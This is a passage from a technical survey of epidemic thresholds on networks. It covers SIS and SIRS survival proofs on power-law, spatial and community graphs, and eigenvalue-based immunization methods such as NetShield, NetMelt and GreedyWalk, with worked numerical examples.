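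To simplify, suppose that a hub with weight r stays infected for e^r units of time and that its infections travel up to r links. Take two hubs, A and B, with weights r_A and r_B. If A can reach B but B cannot reach A, the infection around B cannot restart the one around A. If each can reach the other, the infection ends only when both hubs lose it at almost the same time. It takes about e^(r_A) × e^(r_B) = e^(r_A + r_B) units of time for that to happen, so the pair behaves like a single hub with weight r_A + r_B.

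For example, let hubs A and B have weights 4 and 3 and lie three links apart. A third hub, C, has weight 8 and is seven links from the nearer of the two. A and B merge because the distance between them does not exceed the smaller weight. Neither could merge with C on its own, but their combined weight of 7 equals the distance to C, so the three form a group with weight 15.

Merging continues until the distance between any two groups exceeds the smaller of their weights. The final groups do not depend on the order of the mergers. Ménard and Singh proved that the SIS threshold is positive if a suitable version of this process, with weights based on degree, produces no infinite group. They applied this to random geometric graphs, which link points within a fixed distance of each other, and to Delaunay triangulations of random points. These were the first networks with unbounded degrees proved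 to have a positive threshold.

In *The contact process on a bipartite spatial network*, Fernley, Hirsch and Valesin (2026) studied spatial networks with two types of node, in which links join only nodes of different types. Each type has its own power-law degree exponent and infection rate, as might be true of a sexually transmitted infection among men and women. When the network has an infinite connected part, the infection can survive at arbitrarily small rates.

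A hub in this model sustains infection if its degree is well above 1/(λ₁λ₂), where λ₁ and λ₂ are the two infection rates. For rates of 0.1 and 0.01, that means well over 1,000 links. Depending on the exponents and rates, the infection survives most easily by moving between such hubs or by spreading directly to nodes of ever higher degree, without reinfection. It can also pass through nodes that are not hubs but are likely to infect a hub of the other type. The probability of survival can differ by orders of magnitude depending on which type is infected first.

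Jahnel and colleagues found that long survival also does not show that λ is above the threshold on some spatial networks. They constructed sparse networks whose infinite limit has a positive threshold, but on which an infection at any λ > 0 lasts longer than e^(N/(log N)^(1+ε)), which grows faster than any power of N. Below the limit's threshold, the infected share still tends to zero.

### Communities without large hubs

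The exponential-tail criterion uses only the degree distribution, which is not enough when nodes form dense groups. *How communities help epidemics persist* (Komjáthy, Seiler and Valesin, 2026) studies graphs in which each node belongs to a random number of communities of random size, and all members of a community are linked to one another. An infection lasts roughly e^(k log(λk)) in a community of k members, which grows faster with k than the e^(λ²k) for a star with k leaves. At λ = 0.1, a community can sustain infection once it has well over 10 members, whereas a star needs well over 100 leaves.

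Let K be the size of a random community and M the number of communities a random node belongs to. Komjáthy and colleagues proved that the threshold is zero if either E[e^(cM)] or E[e^(cK log K)] is infinite for every c > 0. The threshold is positive if, for some c > 0, both E[e^(cM)] and E[e^(K log(cK))] are finite. A small gap remains between the two conditions on K.

If community sizes follow a geometric distribution and each node belongs to a bounded number of communities, the degree distribution has an exponential tail. The network with communities has a threshold of zero, although a configuration-model network with the same degrees would have a positive threshold. If community sizes follow a Poisson distribution instead, large communities are rare enough for the threshold to be positive.

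## Proofs about immunity: where SIRS falls between SIS and SIR

The SIS proofs rely on hubs becoming susceptible again as soon as they recover. Even brief immunity greatly shortens the time that a hub can sustain an infection, and physicists expected this to restore a positive threshold for γ above 3. Mathematicians have since proved that it does not, although the difference may only appear in networks far larger than any real one.

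### The hub-lifetime prediction

Ferreira and colleagues based the expectation on their 2015 criterion, which compares how long an infection lasts around a hub with how long it needs to reach another hub. For SIRS, they approximate one cycle at a hub with k links. The hub is infected for one unit of time, infects about λk neighbours and then stays immune for a random time t, which averages 1/ω. When it becomes susceptible again, a share e^(−t) of those neighbours is still infected, and each transmits back with a probability of about λ. The infection ends if none of them does. For small λ and large λ²k, the probability of this is

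ω ∫ e^(−ωt) (1 − λ²e^(−t))^k dt ≈ Γ(1 + ω) / (λ²k)^ω,

where Γ(1 + ω) is a constant, equal to 1 for ω = 1 and 2 for ω = 2. The infection around the hub therefore lasts for a time of order (λ²k)^ω, a power of k, whereas in SIS it lasts exponentially long.

Immunity hardly changes the time needed to reach another hub, because the infection travels through nodes that have not yet had it. For the largest hubs in a network of N nodes, this time grows as N^((γ−3)b/(γ−1)), where b = ln(1 + 1/λ)/ln κ and κ is again the average number of onward links. The lifetime grows as N^(ω/(γ−1)). Since both are powers of N, the larger exponent decides, and hubs can keep reinfecting each other only if

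λ > 1 / (κ^(ω/(γ−3)) − 1).

At γ = 4 and a minimum degree of 3, κ is about 4.1. With ω = 1, the condition requires λ above 0.32. The network as a whole can sustain the infection without relying on hubs at the heterogeneous mean-field threshold, which is lower, at about 0.20, so the threshold should settle near 0.20. With ω = 2, hubs can reinfect each other once λ exceeds 0.06, so the threshold should fall as the network grows and level off only around 0.06. For γ below 3, the time the infection takes to travel between hubs stays bounded while its lifetime around a hub grows, so the predicted threshold is zero for every ω above zero.

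Simulations on networks of up to 100 million nodes agreed with this. At γ = 4, the threshold levelled off for ω up to 1 and was still falling for ω = 2 and ω = 5. At γ = 2.2 and γ = 2.7, it kept falling roughly as 1/Λ₁, even at ω = 0.1.

### Survival on a star

The part of the prediction that concerns a single hub is correct. Friedrich, Göbel and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of the survival time of the SIRS process via expansion*, proved that the average survival time on a star with k leaves is at most of order k^ω log k, however high the infection rate. Lam, Nguyen and Yang (2024), in *Optimal Bound for Survival Time of the SIRS Process on Star Graphs*, then found the exact order. For λ between a constant times 1/√k and 1/2, it is

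(λ²k)^ω + log k.

For higher λ it is k^ω, and for lower λ it is at most log k. At λ = 0.1, this formula with its constants set to 1 and Jo's formula for SIS give the following survival times:

| Model | Survival time | 10,000 leaves | 20,000 leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIS | exponential in k | 10^34 | 10^70 |
| SIRS, ω = 2 | (λ²k)² + log k | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| SIRS, ω = 1 | λ²k + log k | 110 | 210 |
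| SIRS, ω = 0.2 | (λ²k)^0.2 + log k | 12 | 13 |

The infection ends when the centre happens to stay immune until nearly all the leaves have recovered. Suppose ω = 1 and 900 leaves are infected when the centre recovers, as in the earlier SIS example. After 6.8 units of time, only about one of them is still infected. Averaged over the possible lengths of immunity, the probability that none of the 900 reinfects the centre is 1 in 82. In SIS, where the centre is susceptible again as soon as it recovers, the probability is about 10^(−37). Raising λ cannot prevent this outcome, because an immune centre cannot be infected.

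The polynomial limit on survival depends on the assumption that immunity ends at a constant rate, under which the centre's immunity occasionally lasts many times longer than average. If it always lasted exactly one unit, 37% of the infected leaves would still be infected each time it ended, and the probability that none of them reinfected the centre would be about 5 × 10^(−14).

Lam and colleagues proved that, when the centre gains immunity, the survival time has the same order whether the leaves also gain immunity or become susceptible again as soon as they recover. If the centre had no immunity, the infection would last far longer.

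### A hub surrounded by smaller hubs

He and colleagues disproved the prediction for networks. They studied the configuration model with a minimum degree of 3 and any γ above 2, starting with every node infected. For every λ > 0, ω > 0 and δ > 0, the infection survives for at least

e^(N^(1−δ))

with a probability that tends to 1 as N grows. This is the bound that Chatterjee and Durrett proved for SIS, and it means that the SIRS threshold is zero.

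The proof replaces the star with a "hierarchical star", a centre linked to k smaller hubs that each have k leaves. While the centre is immune, each smaller hub and its leaves can sustain the infection for a time that grows as a power of k, k^c. Once the centre is susceptible again, any infected hub can reinfect it, and the centre can then reinfect the hubs that have lost the infection. The centre's immunity can end the infection only if it outlasts the infection at the smaller hubs, which has probability about e^(−ωk^c). On a plain star, the immunity has to last only about log k, which has probability about k^(−ω). The second layer therefore turns a polynomial survival time into one that is exponential in a power of k.

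Large power-law networks contain many hierarchical stars. A random neighbour of a hub has at least k links with probability of order k^(−(γ−2)), so a hub needs about k^(γ−1) links to have k such neighbours. About N/k^((γ−1)²) hubs have that many links. If k is N^ε for a small enough ε, there are more than N^(1−δ) of these hubs, and the proof shows that the network contains that many hierarchical stars with no nodes in common. The rest of the proof follows Chatterjee and Durrett's argument for SIS, with hierarchical stars in place of single hubs.

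One infected node, chosen at random, is enough for the infection to survive for the same length of time with a probability that stays above a positive constant as N grows, whatever the states of the other nodes. As in SIS, the infection reaches a hub with N^ε links through nodes of increasingly high degree.

He and colleagues note that their proof also works, with minor changes, when a susceptible node becomes infected at rate λ regardless of how many of its neighbours are infected. Removing immunity from that model can only prolong the infection, so the threshold must also be zero for the corresponding variant of SIS. Cota, Mata and Ferreira's simulations at γ = 3.5 had suggested a positive threshold.

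### When more infection leads to less

In SIS, extra infections at the start can never reduce the number of infected nodes later. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that they can once infected nodes can become immune. Take a chain of three nodes, A, B and C, with only A infected at time 0. A infects B at time 2 and recovers soon afterwards, and B infects C at time 3. If B is also infected at time 0, recovers at time 1 and is still immune at time 2, A cannot infect it then, so the infection ends when A recovers and never reaches C.

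To prove long survival in SIS, it is enough to find a star that sustains the infection on its own, because infection from the rest of the network can only help. In SIRS, an infection from outside the star can make the hub immune at the wrong moment. Only upper bounds on survival time carry over directly from SIS to SIRS. Friedrich and colleagues show that SIRS never outlasts SIS when both processes start from the same state and use the same random events.

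To obtain a lower bound, He and colleagues look for events that guarantee infection whatever the rest of the network does. Their construction schedules all possible transmissions, recoveries and losses of immunity at random times in advance, and an event has no effect if the node is in the wrong state when it occurs. Suppose that the centre of a star is infected for an initial period of length k^(−1/3). Some leaves have a schedule with three properties:

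- a loss of immunity in the first half of the period;
- a transmission from the centre in the second half;
- no recovery before time (log k)/4.

Such a leaf is infected at the end of the period and stays infected until time (log k)/4, whether it began susceptible, infected or immune and whatever its other neighbours did. Only a tiny share of leaves qualify, but with high probability there are at least k^(1/24) of them, which is enough to reinfect the centre. Since the guarantee depends only on events inside the star, the outcomes in separate stars are independent.

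Lam and Nguyen use a simplified process that ignores some transmissions. A transmission to a node counts only if the last recovery or loss of immunity scheduled at that node was a loss of immunity, which ensures that the node is not immune. An infected node then infects a given neighbour before recovering with a probability of at least

λω / ((1 + λ)(1 + ω) + 1).

For λ = 0.1 and ω = 1, this is about 3%, compared with 9% for a neighbour that is susceptible throughout.

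Chatterjee and colleagues instead let susceptible nodes become immune at the same rate as infected ones. In both simplified processes, immunity does not depend on which nodes have been infected, so extra infections cannot block later ones. Every node infected in the simplified process is also infected in SIRS, so if the infection survives in the simplified process, it also survives in SIRS.

Chatterjee and colleagues also obtained the bound e^(N^(1−δ)) for γ above 3 with this method and the same two-layer structure, which they call a "star of stars". For γ between 2 and 3, they obtained only e^(N^ε) for some small ε, because they use one such structure instead of many. Their SIRS result is a corollary of a theorem about infected people who isolate themselves. They note that a first version of their paper appeared several months before the other proofs for networks.

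### Connected stars and dense cores

An infection can also outlast a hub's immunity without a two-layer structure. In *Reemergence of the Epidemic Threshold in SIRS Infections on Connected Stars*, Göbel, Klodt and Krejca (2026) studied m stars with k leaves each, whose centres form a connected group that can be as simple as a chain.

They treat each star as a single unit that is active or inactive. An active star loses its infection with a probability p per unit of time, where p is of order (λ²k)^(−ω) apart from a small change in the exponent. It activates an inactive neighbour at a rate of order λ. If λ is much larger than mp, the number of active stars usually rises again before it reaches zero, and the average survival time is at least of order

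(1/mp) · (λ/mp)^(m−1).

For example, let each star have a million leaves, with λ = 0.1 and ω = 1. If we ignore the small change in the exponent and set all constants to 1, p is 0.0001. The infection then lasts about 10,000 units of time on one star and about 10^21 on ten connected stars.

With ten stars, the average survival time is still only polynomial in k, although the degree is much higher. Göbel and colleagues explain that for any fixed number of stars, all the centres will at some point be immune at the same time for long enough that every leaf recovers. If the number of stars grows as (ln N)² and each has at least N^c leaves for some c > 0, the average survival time is at least of order N^(ln N), which grows faster than any polynomial in N.

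They found such groups in three models of power-law networks with γ between 2 and 3: hyperbolic random graphs, geometric inhomogeneous random graphs and Chung–Lu graphs. In all three, the nodes of highest degree are linked to one another. The infection rate that guarantees long survival falls as N grows, and it falls faster for larger ω. At γ = 2.8, it falls roughly as N^(−0.19) for ω = 1 and N^(−0.25) for ω = 5. As ω increases further, the exponent approaches −0.28, which is also the exponent for 1/Λ₁ on these networks. The "threshold" in the paper's title is thus an infection rate that tends to zero as N grows.

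Friedrich and colleagues had already proved that an infection survives for a long time on hyperbolic random graphs if the infection rate is above order N^(−(3−γ)/2). Their proof uses the dense links among the largest hubs. The connected-stars bound is lower if γ exceeds 2 + 1/√(2ω + 1), which is 2.58 for ω = 1. Close to γ = 3, the dense group has few nodes, but the hubs still have many leaves.

For the configuration model with γ between 2 and 3, Lam and Nguyen improved the survival time to e^(cN), where c depends on λ, ω and the degree distribution. This is the best possible order, because SIRS cannot last longer than SIS. Their proof uses a core that contains a fixed share of all nodes, in which every small group of nodes has many direct neighbours. It does not require any hub to hold the infection for long. An infected core node passes the infection to a given neighbour within one unit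 of time with probability q, and the core is chosen so that each small group has at least 3/q times as many neighbours as members. Each small infected group then leads to about three times as many infected nodes one unit later, and almost certainly to at least twice as many unless the group is very small. For γ above 3, large hubs are seldom neighbours, so this construction cannot be used.

### Gradual immunity and isolation by neighbours

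Immunity can also fade instead of ending all at once. *Gradually Declining Immunity Retains the Exponential Duration of Immunity-Free Diffusion* (2025) compares the two cases on a star, with the same expected degree of immunity in both. In SIRS, a node is still fully immune s time units after recovery with probability e^(−ωs). With gradual immunity, every node blocks a share e^(−ωs) of the transmissions it receives s time units after recovery.

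This small change removes most of the effect of immunity. The infection's survival time grows faster than any polynomial in the number of leaves once the infection rate reaches the same threshold as in SIS. With gradual immunity, the centre never has an unusually long period of complete protection. In the earlier example with 900 infected leaves, λ = 0.1 and ω = 1, the probability that no leaf reinfects the centre drops from 1 in 82 to less than 10^(−18).

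*Gradually Declining Immunity Retains the Exponential Duration of Immunity-Free Diffusion* concludes that immunity is of little use unless it stays at its full level for some time. For stars, the calculation with a fixed immunity of one unit suggests a stricter condition, because the survival time is still exponential when complete immunity lasts for a fixed time. The survival time is polynomial only if complete immunity sometimes lasts long enough for almost all the leaves to recover.

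Chatterjee and colleagues found a form of protection that does produce a positive threshold. In their "vigilance" model, each healthy node isolates each infected neighbour at rate α, and isolated nodes later become susceptible again. A hub with 1,000 healthy neighbours and α = 0.2 remains infectious for only about 0.005 units of time on average. If λ is below α, isolation is more likely than transmission along every link between an infected and a healthy node. The number of infected nodes therefore tends to fall, and the infection almost certainly dies out within a time proportional to N on any network. In their other model, infected nodes isolate themselves at the same rate whatever their degree, and the threshold is zero for γ above 3, as in SIRS.

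### Why simulations suggested a positive threshold

The simulated threshold at γ = 4 and ω = 1 stopped falling as the networks grew, but the proofs imply that it must fall again in larger networks. The hub-lifetime criterion does not predict this second decline because it compares two separate hubs and leaves out the smaller hubs next to them.

By a rough calculation, the two-layer mechanism requires a network far too large to simulate. At λ = 0.1 and ω = 1, a smaller hub with 1,000 links holds the infection for about ten units of time, which is longer than most of the centre's immune periods. At γ = 4, only about one in 150,000 neighbours of a hub has that many links. The largest hub in a network of 100 million nodes has only about 1,200 links, so it will almost never have such a neighbour. A hub needs about 1.5 million links to have ten such neighbours, which is typical of the largest hub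 in a network of some 2 × 10^17 nodes. For lower ω, the required hubs are even larger. Other arrangements of hubs might sustain the infection in smaller networks.

The constants in the proofs give no better estimate. He and colleagues prove that a hierarchical star of size k stays active for a time of at least e^(k^a), where a = min(λ, ω, 1)/1,600. For λ = 0.1, ω = 1 and k equal to a million, k^a is about 1.001, so the guaranteed time is less than three time units.

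The criterion of Ferreira and colleagues may therefore remain the better guide for a real network with γ above 3 and slow loss of immunity, even though it gives the wrong limit. It predicts that an infection with λ well below the heterogeneous mean-field threshold dies out fairly soon, and no proof contradicts this for networks of realistic size.

In the limit of large networks, the threshold changes abruptly at ω = 0. With γ = 3.5 and a minimum degree of 3, it is close to 0.2 for SIR (ω = 0) but zero for SIRS with any ω above zero. In a finite network, survival should change gradually as ω increases, as it does on a star.

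### Unproved cases

Nobody has determined how fast the SIRS threshold falls for γ above 3, or whether the survival time there reaches e^(cN). The theorems for this range concern only how long the infection lasts, not how many nodes it infects. SIRS has no known counterpart to the duality that gives the infected share in SIS, so an SIRS infection might persist for an exponentially long time in a vanishing share of the network.

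The proofs also do not cover degree distributions between a power law and an exponential. For an exponential tail, the SIRS threshold cannot be zero, because SIS already dies out quickly at small λ. For a tail that falls as e^(−√k), the SIS threshold is zero, but the proof by He and colleagues does not apply because the hubs are too small to form the hierarchical stars of size N^ε that it requires.

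For random networks with a giant component but no large hubs, Lam and Nguyen proved that an SIRS infection survives for a time e^(cN) when both λ and ω are large enough. On an infinite tree, an SIR infection can spread outwards forever but can never return to the root, whereas an SIS infection can return infinitely often. They proved that an SIRS infection can also do this, for example when ω = 2 and λ is above 4/3 on a tree where the number of branches at each node follows a Poisson distribution with mean 9.

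SIRS may not always have a single threshold. Because additional infections can reduce later infection, survival at one infection rate λ does not imply survival at a higher one. For an infinite line of nodes with small ω, Lam and Nguyen leave open whether the infection keeps returning at every sufficiently high λ or dies out at some arbitrarily high values of λ.

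## Tests of immunization by lowering the largest eigenvalue

An SIS infection dies out quickly if λ is below 1/Λ₁, so lowering Λ₁ protects a network against a wider range of infection rates. Vaccinating a person or patching a computer removes a node and all its links, while keeping two people apart or blocking a connection between two routers removes a single link. If only m removals are allowed, the task is to choose the nodes or links whose removal lowers Λ₁ the most.

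### Why the best set is hard to find

There are about 10^242 ways to choose 100 nodes out of 10,000, far too many to try them all. Van Mieghem, Stevanović and colleagues (2011), in *Decreasing the spectral radius of a graph by link removals*, proved that choosing the best set to remove is NP-hard for both links and nodes. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size.

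The proof for links starts with a network of N nodes and N − 1 + m links, so removing m links leaves N − 1. Of all networks with N nodes and N − 1 links, a single chain through all the nodes has the smallest Λ₁, which is 2cos(π/(N + 1)). An algorithm that always found the best m links to remove would therefore determine whether the original network contains a route that visits every node exactly once, which is an NP-hard problem. The proof for nodes is similar. If all but k nodes are removed, Λ₁ falls to zero only if no two of the remaining k share a link, and finding k such nodes is also NP-hard.

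A greedy method removes the link whose loss lowers Λ₁ most, recalculates Λ₁ and repeats. Van Mieghem and colleagues compared it with the true optimum for three removals on a million random graphs of 10 nodes. It chose the same three links in 51% of cases and three entirely different ones in 6%. These figures slightly understate how well the greedy method performs, because several sets of links can be equally good.

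### Link and node scores

Even the greedy method has to recalculate Λ₁ for every candidate. Most algorithms instead estimate the effect of a removal from the leading eigenvector x, scaled so that its squared entries add up to 1. For this vector,

Λ₁ = Σ_i Σ_j A_ij x_i x_j,

where each link ij contributes 2x_i x_j. The largest eigenvalue of any network is the highest value that this double sum can reach with a vector of length 1. After the removal of link ij, the old vector still gives Λ₁ − 2x_i x_j, so the new largest eigenvalue cannot be lower than that. Removing the link therefore lowers Λ₁ by at most

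2x_i x_j.

Removing node i removes all its links. Since the entries of its neighbours add up to Λ₁x_i, the link scores add up to

2Λ₁x_i².

The limit 2Λ₁x_i² is exact for the hub of a star, where x_i² is 1/2 and Λ₁ falls to zero. For most nodes it is about twice the true effect, because the original eigenvector still has weight on the removed node. Setting that entry to zero and rescaling the others gives a tighter limit of Λ₁x_i²/(1 − x_i²), or about Λ₁x_i² when x_i is small. Van Mieghem and colleagues' estimate of how many long closed walks (walks that return to their starting node) pass through node i also implies Λ₁x_i². In a network of 101 nodes, all linked to one another, removing one node lowers Λ₁ from 100 to 99. The tighter limit gives exactly 1, while 2Λ₁x_i² gives 1.98.

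The link score can be too high by the same factor of two. On a star with 10,000 leaves, cutting off one leaf lowers Λ₁ by 0.005, from 100 to 99.995, but the link's score is 0.01. The factor of two doesn't affect the ranking of single nodes, but it matters when someone uses the scores to work out how many removals will bring Λ₁ below a target.

### Algorithms based on the adjacency matrix

Van Mieghem and colleagues tested eight ways of choosing one link to remove on a million random graphs of 20 nodes. The product x_i x_j came closest to the optimum, ahead of scores based on the degrees of the two nodes. Choosing the link that lies on the most shortest paths was clearly worse. In larger random graphs, removing the best link lowered Λ₁ by about 2.75/N, compared with 2/N for a link chosen at random. Removing one link from a network without hubs therefore lowers Λ₁ only slightly, even if the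 link is well chosen.

*On the vulnerability of large graphs* (Tong, Prakash and colleagues, 2010) introduced NetShield, which chooses nodes to immunize by calculating a "shield value" for a set S of nodes.

Σ_{i∈S} 2Λ₁x_i² − Σ_{i,j∈S} A_ij x_i x_j.

The first sum counts a link between two members of S twice, and the second corrects for this. The shield value is therefore the sum of the scores of all removed links, which makes it an upper limit on the fall in Λ₁. NetShield repeatedly adds the node that raises the shield value most, so it tends to select nodes with large entries that are not linked to one another. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2015) developed the method further in *Node Immunization on Large Graphs*.

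The corresponding method for links is NetMelt, which ranks links by x_i x_j. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2016), in *Eigen-Optimization on Large Graphs by Edge Manipulation*, tested it on nine maps of the Internet with 633 to 13,947 nodes. On a map with 2,504 nodes and 9,446 links, removing 50 links lowered Λ₁ by 3.8, compared with 2.0 for the next best method, which ranked links by how many others they connect to. When they simulated SIS after removing 200 links, NetMelt left the fewest nodes infected, and only NetMelt made a visible difference against a stronger infection.

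The theoretical support for NetMelt is weaker than these results. Chen and colleagues show that when m links are removed, the sum of their scores predicts the fall in Λ₁ with an error of order m, if the gap between the two largest eigenvalues is at least 2√m. But removing m links cannot lower Λ₁ by more than m, so the permitted error can be as large as the effect. They also report correlations of 0.92 to 1.00 between predicted and actual eigenvalues after random removals, but a high correlation does not rule out an error by a constant factor, such as the factor of two on a star.

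In another test, they removed up to ten nodes with NetShield, then used NetMelt to remove as many links from the original network as those nodes had. NetMelt always lowered Λ₁ more, since many links of an important node lead to unimportant nodes. The best set of links must lower Λ₁ at least as much as removing the nodes does, because the nodes' own links are one of the possible sets. Removing nodes may still be cheaper if patching one router costs less than blocking its hundreds of connections.

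Neither method has a guaranteed limit on how far it can fall short of the optimum. In *Approximation Algorithms for Reducing the Spectral Radius To Control Epidemic Spread*, Saha, Adiga and colleagues (2015) constructed networks where ranking links by x_i x_j, or by the product of the two degrees, can require removing on the order of N/Λ*² times the minimum number of links to bring Λ₁ below a target Λ*.

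Their own algorithm, GreedyWalk, counts closed walks of a fixed length ℓ. The number of such walks is the sum of all the eigenvalues, each raised to the power ℓ, so the largest eigenvalues dominate it when ℓ is large. GreedyWalk repeatedly removes the link that lies on the most closed walks, until fewer than NΛ*^ℓ walks are left. If ℓ is a large enough multiple of log N, Λ₁ then exceeds the target Λ* by at most a small chosen percentage. GreedyWalk removes at most of order log N · log k_max times the minimum number of links. For a million nodes and a largest degree of 650, that factor is about 90 before constants, so the guarantee is loose.

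On 11 networks, the largest a YouTube network of 1.1 million nodes, GreedyWalk gave a lower Λ₁ than every other ranking for the same share of links removed. The difference from the eigenvector, degree and PageRank scores was at least 10–20%. A hybrid that used either the eigenvector or the degree score at each step, whichever lowered Λ₁ more, came fairly close to GreedyWalk on many of the networks. Walk lengths near 2 log N gave the best results, and very short walks gave much worse ones.

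One likely reason for the advantage is that closed walks also reflect structures whose eigenvalues are only slightly below Λ₁. If a network contains two separate stars with 10,000 and 9,900 leaves, nearly all of the leading eigenvector's weight is on the larger star, but removing that star lowers Λ₁ only from 100 to 99.5. Recalculating the eigenvector after each batch of removals, as one variant of NetMelt does, reduces this problem.

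GreedyWalk is slow on large networks, so Saha and colleagues first prune the network. They cut links from every node with more than Λ*² links, because such a node would keep Λ₁ above the target Λ* on its own. They also thin out any core in which every node has at least Λ* links to other core nodes. Pruning made the algorithm up to ten times faster with almost the same results. They measured how far the eigenvalue falls but did not simulate epidemics, so their tests do not show how many infections this prevents.

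### Selecting nodes by the non-backtracking matrix

For SIR, the relevant eigenvalue is μ₁, from the non-backtracking matrix. Torres, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Node Immunization with Non-backtracking Eigenvalues*, calculated how μ₁ changes when a node c is removed. The removal destroys the walks that reach c from one neighbour and leave through another. If the neighbours have degrees d_i, the number of such walks with one further link at each end is

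(Σ (d_i − 1))² − Σ (d_i − 1)²,

which Torres and colleagues call the X-degree of c. A node with three neighbours of degree 4 has an X-degree of 9² − 27 = 54. A more accurate score replaces d_i − 1 with the neighbour's centrality in the leading non-backtracking eigenvector. Dividing that score by μ₁² gives a close estimate of the fall in μ₁.

The choice of method made little difference on artificial networks with large hubs. Removing 1% of the nodes from preferential-attachment networks lowered μ₁ by 62.9% with the eigenvector-based score, 62.8% with plain degree and 61.4% with NetShield. The differences were larger on small-world networks, where all nodes have similar degrees. Removing 3% of the nodes there lowered μ₁ by 4.6%, 3.7% and 2.9% respectively. NetShield is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it is designed to lower Λ₁ rather than μ₁.

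On large real networks, Torres and colleagues ran only three faster methods: degree, X-degree and Collective Influence, a score based on the degrees of a node and of others near it. After the removal of 100 nodes, μ₁ had fallen by these percentages:

| Network | Degree | Collective Influence | X-degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet map | 71.7 | 78.3 | 75.9 |
| Slashdot (social) | 23.7 | 28.1 | 30.3 |
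| Twitter (social) | 41.1 | 42.9 | 43.4 |
| Notre Dame (web pages) | 14.4 | 14.4 | 19.2 |
| Sydney (transport) | 0.0 | 7.4 | 9.5 |

Choosing nodes by degree failed on the Sydney network because the highest-degree nodes lay outside the 2-core, the part of the network that remains after repeatedly removing nodes with only one link. Torres and colleagues proved that removing a node outside the 2-core leaves every non-zero eigenvalue of the non-backtracking matrix unchanged.

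X-degree does not always avoid such nodes, and the first node it selected in Sydney also had no effect. The score depends only on the network within two links of a node, so it is high for a hub whose neighbours have many leaves, even if the whole structure is a tree. The eigenvector-based score does not have this fault. These tests also measured only the eigenvalue.

### A hub whose removal changes little

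Suppose the hub of a star with 10,000 leaves has one link to a random network of a million nodes with 50 links each. The largest eigenvalue is 100 for the star alone and 50 for the random network alone, so Λ₁ for the combined network is about 100 and the leading eigenvector is localized on the star. Every method based on Λ₁ removes the hub first. Λ₁ then falls to 50, and the predicted SIS threshold 1/Λ₁ doubles from 0.01 to 0.02.

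The large network's own threshold is about 0.02, and removing the hub does not change it. At λ = 0.03, mean-field theory predicts that a third of the network's million nodes are infected, with or without the hub. Removing the hub matters mainly between the two predicted thresholds. At λ = 0.015, for example, mean-field theory predicts about 80 infected leaves around the hub. Even that infection would not last long in the exact process, because λ²k is only 2.25.

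An alternative is to leave the hub in place and immunize a random 10% of the large network:

| | No immunization | Hub removed | Random 10% of large network removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Λ₁ of the whole network | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| SIS threshold of the large network (mean-field) | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.022 |
| μ₁ of the whole network | 49 | 49 | 44 |
| SIR threshold | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.023 |

Immunizing 100,000 nodes raises the threshold for a wide epidemic by about a tenth but leaves Λ₁ at 100. An algorithm designed only to lower Λ₁ would therefore rate these removals as useless and removing the hub as highly effective.

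The non-backtracking matrix gives the right answer here. The hub lies outside the 2-core and has X-degree zero, so removing it leaves μ₁ at 49. In an SIR outbreak at λ = 0.03, an infected hub would infect about 290 leaves, a negligible number in a network of a million nodes.

The same thing can happen on real networks. By Castellano and Pastor-Satorras's rule, Λ₁ is close to the larger of two values, one set by the largest hub and the other by the densest core. Once immunization has lowered the larger value below the other, lowering it further does not reduce Λ₁, and the hub or core that sets the other value may be the one that sustains a wide epidemic.

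### Which eigenvalue to lower for SIS and for SIR

For SIS and SIRS, Λ₁ is the safer eigenvalue to lower, because an infection with λ below 1/Λ₁ is guaranteed to die out quickly on any network. Lowering μ₁ does not guarantee this. A method based on μ₁ would not immunize any node in a star with a million leaves, although an SIS infection at λ = 0.1 would survive there for an extremely long time.

If the budget is too small to bring Λ₁ below 1/λ, a fall in Λ₁ is not a reliable measure of success. It is then better either to check where the leading eigenvector is concentrated and calculate the threshold of the rest of the network separately, or to simulate the epidemic.

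For SIR, μ₁ is a better target than Λ₁, although lowering it may prevent only a small outbreak if its eigenvector is also localized. Torres and colleagues recommend μ₁ for SIS as well, arguing that it approximates the threshold better than Λ₁. But in the simulations at γ = 3.2, SIS persisted below 1/μ₁, which is evidence against this advice for networks with γ above 3. For γ below 5/2, the two eigenvalues are close on random power-law networks, so the choice matters much less.

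### Removing every node above a maximum degree

Random immunization does not restore a positive SIS threshold on a power-law network. If it removes 10% of the nodes, each remaining hub keeps about 90% of its links, and the degrees still follow a power law with the same γ.

Capping the degree guarantees a nonzero SIS threshold. If immunization leaves no node with more than M links, Λ₁ is at most M, because the largest eigenvalue never exceeds the largest degree. The exact SIS threshold is then at least 1/M, however large the network. For λ = 0.1, removing every node with 10 or more links is therefore certain to put the threshold above λ. In the earlier network of a million nodes with γ = 3.5 and a minimum degree of 3, that means immunizing about 4% of the nodes.

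Far fewer removals are probably enough. A hub needs roughly 1/λ² = 100 links to sustain the infection, and only about 100 nodes in that network have more than that. Without them, the infection would have to persist in the rest of the network, where the heterogeneous mean-field threshold is at least 0.14, above λ = 0.1.

*Targeted Immunisation Thresholds for the Contact Process on Power-Law Trees* makes this kind of argument rigorous for infinite random trees when λ is small. The infection's survival probability is similar to that without immunization if the maximum permitted degree is above a certain level, and far smaller or zero if it is below another level of the same order. Removing only some of the dangerous hubs may therefore barely reduce the chance that the infection survives.

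The 2026 results of Fernley and colleagues for networks with two types of node suggest another way to make hubs less dangerous, although they do not deal with immunization. Halving the infection rate in just one direction roughly doubles the number of links that hubs of both types need to sustain an infection.

### Recovery rates in proportion to degree

One can make hubs recover faster instead of removing them. Borgs, Chayes, Ganesh and Saberi analysed this approach in *How to Distribute Antidote to Control Epidemics* (2010). Suppose a node with k links recovers at rate ck instead of 1. While infected, it transmits at a total rate of at most λk, so it causes at most λ/c new infections on average before it recovers. If c exceeds λ, the infection dies out on any network, in both SIS and SIR. With c = 2λ, a single case leads to at most two infections on average, including the first.

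These recovery rates also eliminate localization. With them, the linearized mean-field equations contain the matrix λA − cD, where D is the diagonal matrix of degrees. At c = λ, this matrix equals −λ times the Laplacian, so its leading eigenvector has the same entry at every node of a connected network.

Making recovery rates proportional to degree can greatly reduce the total recovery rate needed. On the star with 10,000 leaves, a uniform recovery rate has to exceed 100λ to guarantee extinction by the eigenvalue bound, for a total of about 1,000,000λ over all nodes. With proportional rates, the hub needs a little over 10,000λ and each leaf a little over λ, for a total of about 20,000λ. However, the hub then has to recover 10,000 times as fast as a leaf, which may be impossible in practice.

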